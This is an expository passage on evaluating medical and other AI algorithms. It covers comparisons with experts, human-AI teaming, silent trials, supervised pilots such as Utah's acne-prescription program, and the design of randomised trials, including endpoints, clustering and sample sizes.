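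The judge in the Microsoft study was o3, the same language model used in the winning system, so it might have favoured answers phrased like its own. To check, Microsoft's doctors graded 112 diagnoses, half from the system and half from the human participants. They disagreed with the judge on whether a diagnosis was correct in only five cases, and in four of those the judge had been too strict.

### Choosing the cases

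The choice of cases determines what the result applies to. Razzaki and colleagues tested Babylon's system only on conditions it covered, which excluded skin conditions, pregnancy and children. They also tested it on 30 of the 45 cases from an earlier study of symptom checkers. Babylon defended this selection by saying that the earlier study had also tested each symptom checker only on relevant cases. In *Paper Review* (2018), Coiera objected that the doctors could not likewise leave out cases they were bad at.

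Such a restriction can reverse a result. Suppose a program covers the conditions of 80 out of 100 patients and diagnoses 72 of those 80 correctly (90%). Doctors diagnose 68 of the same 80 correctly (85%), so a test on these patients favours the program. But the doctors also correctly diagnose 14 of the other 20 patients, and the program misses all 20. Over all 100 patients, the doctors make 82 correct diagnoses and the program makes 72. The same thing can happen in software if evaluators test a fault-finding program only on the types of fault it can recognise.

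Evaluators often choose difficult cases because easy ones do not separate good performers from bad. The *New England Journal of Medicine* selects hard, instructive cases, so a low score for general doctors is not surprising. Because none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms, which matter most where disease is rare. A system that readily suspects unusual diseases could do very well on these cases but order many needless tests in an ordinary clinic.

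The score can also give common conditions more weight. When Razzaki and colleagues did this, the share of cases in which the system listed the right condition rose from 80.0% to 97.9%. One doctor's share fell from 80.9% to 52.0%, largely because that doctor had missed a single very common condition. That doctor had 47 cases, and the weighted score depended too heavily on a few of them to be reliable. A random sample of real patients would reflect how common each condition is without weighting, but it would have to be much larger to include enough rare diseases.

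### Experts, tools and time

Of the 21 doctors in the Microsoft study, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had a median of 12 years' experience. In practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether to compare such a system with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team.

The doctors worked alone, through a text chat. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, because the published cases and their solutions are online. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. In the MYCIN study, by contrast, the human prescribers could use any textbook and take as long as they liked.

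These conditions probably account for part of the gap between 80% and 20%, but the study cannot show how much. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since even the best doctor reached only 41%. The doctors worked on only the 56 most recent cases, but these were not harder, since the AI systems tended to do better on them than on all 304. The result shows that the system far outperforms unaided generalists on specialists' problems. That is relevant to a remote clinic with no specialist to call, but less so to a hospital where doctors consult colleagues and look things up. A test on unpublished cases would let the doctors use their usual tools without finding the answers.

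The study also shows why a comparison should include simpler versions of the algorithm. The o3 model on its own got 78.6% right, but ordered tests that cost an average of $7,850 per case. One version of MAI-DxO got 79.9% right for about $2,400, while the human doctors spent $2,963. The panel of simulated doctors therefore cut o3's testing costs by more than two-thirds but added little to its accuracy.

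### Scoring and one poor doctor

Doctor B, one of the seven doctors in the Babylon study, did much worse than the others and saw the most cases. The table shows how the averages change without Doctor B. Recall is the share of cases in which the list included the right condition, and precision is the share of listed conditions that were right. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

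| Measure | Babylon's system | All seven doctors | Without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Precision | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| F1 score | 57.1% | 57.0% | 58.7% |

With Doctor B, the system is narrowly ahead of the doctors' average on precision and F1. Coiera pointed out that without Doctor B, the doctors are ahead on precision, recall and F1. Babylon replied that Doctor B was a registered doctor who saw real patients, and that even without Doctor B the system performed similarly to two of the others. Both statements are true, and dropping a participant after seeing the results would itself be a form of selection. But the system's recall was lower than each of the other six doctors'. The more basic problem is that an average over seven people depends heavily on each of them.

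Razzaki and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. The system's recall of 80 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, gives an interval of 75.6% to 92.3% for the doctors' average. These data are compatible with the system being slightly better than the doctors or considerably worse.

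Evaluators who want to claim that an algorithm and experts are comparable should decide in advance how large a difference they would accept. If both get about 80% right on 100 cases each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±11 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±5 would take about 490 cases each. Giving both the same cases usually reduces that number, because neither can then get an easier set. In Babylon's study, the system was tested on all 100 cases and each doctor on between 47 and 78. Adding cases does not make up for having too few doctors, so a claim about doctors in general also requires a larger sample of them.

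The choice of measure can also decide the winner. On the 30 cases from the earlier study, doctors put the right condition first 75.3% of the time and the system 70.0%. When a place in the top three was enough, the system scored 96.7% and doctors 90.3%. *How to Check the Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Solutions* (2019), a letter to a medical journal, describes a more extreme example from a 2016 conference, where an IBM team presented results in which its Watson system beat clinicians at diagnosis. Questioning revealed that the clinicians were trainees and that Watson got credit if the right answer was anywhere among up to 50 suggestions.

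### People with the system and people without it

Comparing an algorithm with experts is most relevant if the algorithm will replace them. If it will only advise, evaluators need to compare people who have the system with people who don't, as Park and colleagues recommend. Measuring the algorithm alone on the same cases is also useful, because people often lose part of its advantage when they use it.

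In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a doctor alone gets 80 right and a program alone gets 90 right. Both are right in 75 cases and both are wrong in five. In the other 20, the program is right in 15 and the doctor in five. A doctor who always knew when to accept the program's answer would get 95 right. A doctor who accepted it in a random half of those 20 cases would get about 85 right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the program alone.

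Experiments have found the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were better when the task was to create something, such as a text. The combination tended to beat both people alone and AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the AI's results worse when the AI was better.

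These experiments mostly predate the wide use of large language models, but some later studies of these models found a similar gap. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written the prompt for that test, whereas the doctors had no training in prompting the model.

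The largest such test with members of the public comes from the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups and gave them written medical scenarios, ten in all. Participants had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as treat the problem at home or call an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

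| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group on either measure. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. Testing the models alone would have shown almost perfect diagnosis. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated conversations did not predict the problems real users had.

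This result strengthens one of the criticisms of the Babylon study. Its "patients" were GPs, who know which symptoms matter and how to describe them, whereas the chatbot was intended for the public. The Oxford study is also limited, because its participants acted out written scenarios instead of describing their own symptoms. Its models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the models already identified conditions in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, so most of the room for improvement on that task is in the conversation with the user, not in medical knowledge.

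### Usability tests and the limits of the laboratory

A usability test can show why people fail to benefit from a good system. Evaluators recruit intended users, give them realistic tasks and watch them work, often asking them to think aloud. They note where users hesitate, which outputs they misread and whether they notice when the system is wrong. They also record the answer each person would have given without the system, to count how often its advice corrects a mistake and how often it causes one. If the advice often causes mistakes but rarely corrects them, users may be relying on it too much.

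A few participants are enough to find common problems. If a label misleads 30% of users, a test with five people has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including at least one of them. If the label misleads only 5%, the chance is 23%, and raising it to 95% takes 59 people. Developers therefore often run several small tests and improve the design after each one. Spiegelhalter's team did this with Predict, a website that shows breast cancer patients and their doctors how different treatments after surgery would affect survival. He recommends testing explanations too, because they can confuse or mislead users.

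Evaluators can compare two designs by randomly assigning each user to one of them. They need fewer people if everyone tries both in random order, but what users learn from the first design may affect how they use the second. When money or time is short, or users are hard to reach, a few usability experts can review the design instead. Park and colleagues warn that these experts need to understand how the users work. For example, an expert may approve a clear alert that a nurse has no time to read.

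MYCIN's developers recommended testing a program's decisions before testing whether users accept it. If the decisions are already known to be good and users still reject the program, the fault must be elsewhere, perhaps in its wording, its speed or the equipment. The developers noted that almost no one had formally tested this kind of program with its users. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, despite its success against the specialists.

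Laboratory tests leave out much of what determines whether a system helps. Participants know that someone is watching, they have one task at a time, and nobody suffers if they are wrong. The cases are complete and ready to enter, whereas in a busy clinic a patient's test results may be late or the patient may forget to mention a symptom. A session of an hour or two cannot show whether people will still read the system's alerts after six months.

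Laboratory studies usually measure surrogate outcomes, such as how often doctors' decisions agree with guidelines. Park and colleagues see these as a way to decide whether a larger trial is worth running and how many people it needs. To learn what happens to people afterwards, researchers have to follow them up. According to former Babylon employees quoted in *Forbes*, the company had no system for finding out whether people who used its chatbot later went to an emergency department, or what a doctor then diagnosed.

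## Silent trials and first supervised use

A system that has done well on prepared cases may still fail on live ones. A silent trial runs it on live cases but hides its output from the people making the decisions. If the system does well, a few people begin to act on its output under close supervision. Both steps are meant to find faults before they harm people or spoil an expensive trial. Neither can show that the system benefits anyone, because neither compares people who have it with people who don't.

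### Running a silent trial

The evaluators first connect the frozen system to the data feed it will use in practice. Live data may arrive late, in a new format or not at all, whereas stored records are usually complete by the time anyone tests a model on them. For example, a stored record may list a blood test under the time a nurse drew the sample, although the result came back three hours later. The evaluators log every input and output with its time, and count any case without an output as a failure.

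In a silent trial, a separate team keeps the algorithm's outputs while staff work as usual. Hidden warnings cannot prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event, so the trial avoids one of the problems that distort measures of accuracy after deployment. But the team may see a warning about a patient whose illness the doctors have missed, so the protocol should state whether anyone will look at the outputs during the trial and when they would tell the doctors.

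The evaluators then wait for the outcomes. If a ward admits 50 patients a day and 2% develop the condition, collecting 100 cases takes about 100 days, plus the time the condition takes to appear. When the outcome takes years, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring an earlier one that correlates with it. Sometimes the outcome is known only for cases that somebody chose to examine. A tax agency that silently tests a program for ranking returns will learn whether a return was accurate only if its staff audit it, so the agency may also need to audit a random sample.

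Before the first case, the evaluators write down the results they would need to proceed. They might require that the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity lie above 80%, that the system raise no more than ten alerts per ward per day, and that it produce an output in at least 95% of cases. A system that caught 90 of 100 sick patients would meet the first criterion, with an interval of 84% to 96%, but one that caught 85 would fail because its interval starts at 78%. Without such a rule, a team that has already promised a launch date can easily find reasons to accept the lower result.

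### The Toronto kidney model

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this kind at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to estimate whether an infant's kidney would need surgery for hydronephrosis, a swelling caused by poor drainage of urine. Many cases resolve without treatment, but some infants have an obstruction that requires surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radiation and a catheter.

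The developers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. On a random 20% of the scans, the model distinguished obstructed kidneys from the others with an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on new scans from the clinic while the doctors treated the children without seeing its predictions.

The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged all 523 scans, including the 387 of kidneys that did not need surgery. Doctors would probably have noticed such a complete failure within days, but because the trial was silent, the failure put no child at risk even in those first days.

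The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks compared with 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% compared with 36%). The image files also differed: the original scans were processed JPEG files, whereas the new ones were PNG files, only some of them processed. The researchers tried several repairs:

| Version of the model | Scans tested | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
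|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random 20% of stored scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Image format corrected, age and side added | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Image format corrected, images only | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained, age and side added | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
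| Retrained, images only | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

Kwong and colleagues present all three changes as problems that they corrected, but their results suggest that the image format caused nearly all of the drop in performance. Adding age and side to the model made little difference, either before or after the format was corrected. Saving the new images as JPEG files before giving them to the model fixed the problem. A test on stored scans could not have revealed it, because those scans were all in the old format.

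The researchers used the first silent trial to choose the repair, then retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans. The model's AUC of 0.91 in the second trial is the best evidence that the repair worked.

The AUC recovered more than the usefulness of the alarms did. The team had set the operating threshold to target 90% sensitivity, because a missed obstruction can damage a kidney. In the second silent trial, the version with age and side caught about 73 of 75 obstructed kidneys but also flagged about 293 of the 636 others, so only about one alarm in five was correct.

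The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because the researchers treated repeated scans of the same child as independent. The second trial included only 28 patients with an obstruction. The outcome was whether the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. A model can predict surgeons' decisions well without showing which operations were necessary.

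The team measured more than accuracy during the silent period. New users needed less than a minute to get a prediction. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared that it would replace their contact with the doctor, so the team planned to explain that it would not.

### Uneven definitions and reporting

Silent trials go by several other names, including "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent trial as a prospective test in the intended clinical setting that affects neither patient care nor the institution's operations. Read strictly, this definition excludes a study that asks nurses to enter extra data for the model,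 because it changes their work.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found researchers differ widely in how they run silent trials and what they measure, and that clear guidelines are lacking. The review included 75 of 891 articles, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the company OwnYourAI's summary of it. Researchers commonly reported technical measures such as the AUC, but often left out how people would work with the system and what patients and staff thought of it.

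A hospital told that a product has "passed a silent trial" should ask whether the system received its data in real time, how many cases it failed to process, and who set the pass mark and when. Even the unusually detailed report from Toronto gives a target for sensitivity but no minimum result for going on to a clinical trial. A good silent trial also doesn't show how staff will respond to the output, which is why *Clinical AI Beyond Development* classifies studies with live but unused outputs separately from studies of systems in use.

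### The first users

In the next step, a small number of people use the output in real work. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Baptiste Vasey and an international group of experts published in 2022, sets out what early clinical studies of this kind should report. According to Fosset and colleagues, it mainly requires studies to describe how the system fits into the workflow, how clinicians interact with it and how it changes during the study. Its checklist also covers the users' training, how often they agreed with the system, and any errors or harm.

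The IDEAL Collaboration, which developed a similar staged approach for new kinds of surgery, explains why these details matter. Faults in the interface often become obvious in the first few cases. Clinicians also need time to learn when to trust the system, and a comparison made before then will underrate it. Suppose doctors make the right decision in 80% of cases without a system. With it, they are right in 70% of their first 20 cases and 85% of later ones. A trial with 40 cases per doctor would find an average of 77.5%, so the system would appear to make doctors worse. A pilot that tracked results case by case would show that the trial should start after each doctor's 20th case.

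Early use can also reveal problems with buildings and equipment. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, had matched specialists on stored photographs. In a study published in 2020, Emma Beede and other Google researchers watched nurses use it in 11 clinics in Thailand. A dark room lets the pupils widen enough for a clear photograph, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Patients also had to wait because slow internet connections meant that uploading their images could take more than a minute.

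The system sensibly rejected images that were too poor to grade reliably. But the clinics had to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist, often in another town, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Suppose 100 people with retinopathy come for screening, and the system rejects the images of 21 and detects the disease in 90% of the rest. It finds 71 of the 100, and whether the 21 are diagnosed depends on whether they travel to the specialist. The detection rate based only on gradable images would still be 90%. A silent trial could have measured the rejections and upload times, but only live use could show how nurses and patients responded to them.

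### Utah's acne prescriptions

When the IDEAL Collaboration welcomed DECIDE-AI, it predicted that a human clinician would always make the final decision for the foreseeable future. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians oversee the system in three stages. The system uses a questionnaire and a face scan, can prescribe only approved topical treatments, and does not treat severe acne.

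For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician checks only a sample. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, describes two physicians in the first stage and a 10% sample each month in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician and a weekly sample.

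To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The rule of three estimates how high the rate of serious errors could still be when none have been observed. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper 95% confidence bound. No serious errors in 100 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and none in 500 with up to about 0.6%. The next table shows how often a system with a given error rate would make no serious errors.

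| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 cases | Chance of none in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.6% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

A system that makes a serious error in one case in 100 would have more than a one-in-three chance of passing the first stage without making one. The second stage would very probably expose it. But even 500 cases without a serious error cannot rule out an error rate of 0.6%, which would mean 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. The rule also depends on reviewers catching every error and on later patients resembling the first 500.

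In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient, so a count of adverse events mainly tests the physicians. Evaluators should count the errors that physicians catch as well as the harm that patients suffer. How often physicians agree with the system is a better measure of its performance, but 95 agreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 2% to 11%. The seriousness of the disagreements also matters, since a physician might only prefer a different cream or might see that the rash is not acne. A physician who has already seen the system's choice may also approve it without deciding independently what to prescribe.

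Utah requires more agreement in a pilot by another company, Legion, whose system renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. If neither group contained a serious error, the upper bounds on the rate of serious errors would be 1.2% and 0.3%, respectively.

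Sampling weakens the check further. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contain a serious error, a random 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of them. Nolla's physicians also review every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a human. These reviews should catch some of the errors the sample misses, but they will miss cases where a patient gets an ineffective cream and gives up.

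The consumer group Public Citizen objected to this kind of design before the acne pilot began, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) of pilots in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But reviewing every case forever would remove much of the saving in physicians' time, so the strength of the objection depends on how much harm an undetected error could do. A bound of 0.6% may be acceptable for mild acne treatments whose side effects are usually reversible, but it would be much harder to accept for a drug that can kill.

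The criteria can also change during the pilot, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company lets the parties amend the safety protocol if all of them sign. They could use this to respond to unexpected problems, but also to lower a target that the system had missed. Publishing each change with its date and reason would let outsiders see why the protocol was changed. Because all the patients in the pilot use the system, even a perfect safety record would not show whether their skin improves more than it would have with a dermatologist or a cream from the pharmacy.

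## Designing a randomised trial of an algorithm

A randomised field trial provides the comparison that a pilot lacks. The evaluators must decide exactly what they are testing, which outcome they will judge it by, whom to randomise and how many cases they need. As in a silent trial, they write these choices into a protocol before the first case.

### What the trial tests

A trial tests a particular version of a model together with its interface, the training users receive and the way it fits into their work. These can change considerably, as they did at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how, in 2024, its clinicians could ask a language model for advice by pressing a button and choosing one of four prompts. They used it in 46.8% of consultations over three months, according to *Safety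 of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a different version, which checks the clinician's notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A trial of the button version would have provided little evidence about the automatic one, even if both had used the same language model.

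If a product has several parts, a trial with two arms cannot show which part produced the effect. J. Wellwood and colleagues avoided this problem in a British trial, published in 1992, of a computer aid for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. Over 29 months, they randomised 40 junior doctors in accident and emergency to four arms. The first worked as usual. The second filled in a structured form for each patient and had to write down an initial diagnosis. The third used the form and a program that calculated the probable diagnosis. The fourth had the form, the program and monthly feedback on their performance.

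According to Spiegelhalter, the program was clumsy to use and only 64% accurate. When it diagnosed appendicitis, it was right less than half the time. Doctors used it in half of the eligible cases, and its result arrived in time in only 39%. It very rarely corrected a wrong initial diagnosis. Yet among patients with non-specific pain, admissions and surgery fell by more than 45%. Spiegelhalter thinks the forms and the computer encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis, so they recognised non-specific pain more often and admitted fewer of these patients, which led to fewer operations.

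Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, recalculated the results for all 5,193 patients. Wellwood co-wrote the review. In the table, a needless operation is one in which the surgeon opened the abdomen and found nothing that required surgery.

| Arm | Doctors | Patients | Admitted | Had a needless operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
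| Usual practice | 12 | 1,610 | 42.8% | 1.9% |
| Forms | 12 | 1,598 | 38.2% | 1.5% |
| Forms and program | 8 | 986 | 38.5% | 1.2% |
| Forms, program and feedback | 8 | 999 | 34.2% | 1.2% |

The numbers of doctors come from Spiegelhalter. Liu and colleagues give 8 for the second arm and 12 for the third, figures that fit the patient numbers less well.

If the trial had included only the first and last arms, readers would probably have credited the program with a fall of 8.6 percentage points in admissions. The separate arms suggest that the forms accounted for 4.6 points and the feedback for 4.3, and that adding the program to the forms made no difference. These estimates are imprecise because each arm had so few doctors. The differences in needless operations could easily be due to chance. The fall of more than 45% is also weaker evidence than the admission rates for all patients, because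 the aids may have influenced which patients received a diagnosis of non-specific pain. Even so, the result matters to a hospital with a limited budget, because Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the computer.

The control group should normally work with its usual tools and without the algorithm. If a simpler aid might do the same job, the trial should test it in a separate arm. For example, a software team testing an AI code reviewer could give a third group of programmers a checklist. Evaluators should also ask what other tools people in the control group use, since some may consult a chatbot on their phones.

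### The endpoint

The primary endpoint is the outcome, chosen in advance, that determines whether the trial succeeded. Most trials have only one because each extra endpoint adds another chance of a false positive. If an algorithm has no effect and evaluators test 20 independent endpoints at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The outcome that matters may be rare or take years to appear, so many trials use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for it. A surrogate is only useful if improving it reliably improves the real outcome. A screening program may detect more small cancers without saving lives if most of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. An algorithm can also improve a surrogate without changing care. Penda's system, for example, lets clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, which may improve the notes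 but not the treatment.

Another option is a composite endpoint, which counts any of several events. Agweyu and colleagues used treatment failure within 14 days. This included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Hospitalisation and death alone were so rare that detecting a modest difference would have taken more than 100,000 patients. But a composite counts a return visit the same as a death, so the trial report should also give each component separately. Van Kessel, Carter and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* that researchers have yet to define suitable endpoints for AI in health care.

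The evaluators must also measure the endpoint the same way in both arms. If a sepsis alert prompts doctors to order more blood tests, they will find more sepsis in the algorithm arm, and the alert will seem to cause the disease. Counts of deaths are less prone to this problem. An agency testing a program that decides benefit claims could audit a random sample of decisions from each arm, rather than count the errors the program reports.

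### Whom to randomise

The simplest design randomises individual cases, as websites do in A/B tests when they show each visitor one of two pages. But if a clinician treats patients in both arms, they may use what they learn from the algorithm to treat control patients too. This contamination makes the algorithm look less effective than it is. Suppose an algorithm cuts bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.5%, but a fifth of the control patients get the same benefit because their clinicians apply what they learned from it. The rate in the control arm then falls to 1.9%, and detecting the smaller difference takes about 50% more patients.

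A cluster-randomised trial reduces contamination by assigning groups, such as all the patients of one clinician, to each arm. Agweyu and colleagues chose this design because clinicians could not realistically switch between working with the system and working without it. Clinicians in the same clinic could still discuss what they had learned, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the system, which affected 45 visits. Randomising whole clinics would have limited the discussions, but the trial had only 16 clinics, and with eight per arm, one unusual clinic could have distorted the result.

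In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the algorithm and the sites switch to it in random order. For example, four groups of clinics might switch one at a time over five periods, so that none has the algorithm in the first period and all have it in the last. This suits an organisation that plans to introduce the algorithm everywhere but cannot do so at once. The analysis has to allow for changes over time, because most of the data with the algorithm come from later periods. If complications were falling anyway, from 10% in the first period to 8% in the last in steps of half a point, pooling the periods would make a useless algorithm seem to cut them from 9.5% to 8.5%. Comparing clinics within the same period removes this error.

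| Design | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The algorithm's effect on one case does not carry over to the next | Contamination |
| Cluster | Users learn from the algorithm, or whole teams use it | Needs more patients, and enough clusters |
| Stepped-wedge | Every site will get the algorithm in stages | Trends over time; the cost of installing it everywhere |

van Kessel and colleagues also list micro-randomised trials, which randomise the same person many times. An app might decide by chance each day whether to send a reminder to exercise. The design suits short-lived effects but not effects that build up as people learn.

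*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared doctors' performance before and after eight centres installed a diagnostic computer. The study included 16,737 patients, more than three times as many as the Wellwood trial. But because it was not randomised, it could not separate the effect of the computer from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Liu and colleagues also objected that each centre had used a different protocol, so the study was in effect eight studies. Of the 15 papers they examined in detail for evidence of impact on patients, only Wellwood's met their criteria.

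### Blinding

Doctors know whether they have the program, but evaluators can often hide the assignment from others. Penda's patients did not know which arm they were in, and neither did the research assistants who telephoned them afterwards or the doctors who judged whether the treatment had failed. Hiding the assignment matters most when the endpoint requires judgement. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the pathologists who examined the removed appendixes in the Wellwood trial knew which aids the doctors had used.

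In a cluster trial, the people who recruit patients should not know which clinicians have the program. Otherwise they may steer sicker patients towards those clinicians, and the arms will differ from the start.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

A superiority trial tests whether the algorithm produces better outcomes than existing practice, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether its outcomes are at most slightly worse. A non-inferiority trial, such as the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, makes sense if the algorithm has another advantage, such as saving staff time. The evaluators must fix the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept, in advance.

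Suppose 2.0% of patients have a bad outcome under existing practice and the margin is 0.5 percentage points. The algorithm is non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below +0.5, and superior if the whole interval lies below zero.

| Change in bad outcomes with the algorithm (95% interval, percentage points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.9 to −0.1 | Superior, and therefore also non-inferior |
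| −0.4 to +0.3 | Non-inferior; superiority not shown |
| −0.3 to +0.8 | Inconclusive |
| +0.1 to +0.4 | Non-inferior, but worse than existing practice |
| +0.6 to +1.4 | Worse by more than the margin |

In the third row, the interval includes a loss of 0.8 points, which is more than the margin allows, so the trial has not shown that the algorithm is "as good as" existing practice, even though the difference is not statistically significant. In the fourth row, the algorithm passes even though it does some harm, so the decision depends on whether the time it saves is worth that harm.

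A generous margin makes the test easy to pass. A margin of half a percentage point allows one more bad outcome per 200 patients, an increase of a quarter. If each new product has to be non-inferior only to the last one, small losses can add up. Agweyu and colleagues set no margin for safety, and they caution that observing no difference in harm would not show that the two arms were equally safe.

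Contamination and low use of the algorithm make the trial arms more alike, so an effective algorithm may fail a superiority trial or a harmful one may pass a non-inferiority trial. In non-inferiority trials, evaluators therefore usually repeat the analysis using only cases in which staff followed the protocol, and check that the two results agree.

### Sample size

For a superiority trial that randomises individuals, a common formula for the number of patients in each arm is

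n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the expected rate of bad outcomes without the algorithm and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false positive if the algorithm has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is as large as the evaluators assumed.

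For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the part in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0148 = 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.005² = 0.000025, so the trial needs about 10,800 patients per arm. This number depends most on the size of the effect. If doctors ignored the algorithm half the time and the rate fell only to 1.75%, the trial would need about 46,200 patients per arm.

A cluster trial needs more patients because the patients of one clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. With an average rate of 2%, even a correlation of 0.01 implies that clinicians' true rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

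The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the sample size. For clusters of equal size, it is

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. With 94 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, which raises the requirement from 10,800 to about 20,800 patients per arm. If the evaluators expect to lose track of 10% of patients, they need to recruit about 23,100.

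| Patients per clinician | Design effect | Patients per arm | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1.46 | 15,800 | 336 |
| 94 | 1.93 | 20,800 | 222 |
| 188 | 2.87 | 31,000 | 165 |

Recruiting more clinicians is more efficient than recruiting more patients per clinician. With fewer than about 108 clinicians per arm, the trial could not reach 80% power however many patients each treated.

Evaluators seldom know the intra-cluster correlation in advance, so they estimate it from past records or a pilot. They may also be tempted to assume a large effect to keep the trial affordable. Agweyu and colleagues planned for treatment failures to fall from 2% to 1% and assumed a design effect of 1.5, which gave a target of 9,000 patients in total. Expecting treatment failures to halve is optimistic, because clinicians are free to ignore the advice being tested.

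### Analysis and stopping rules

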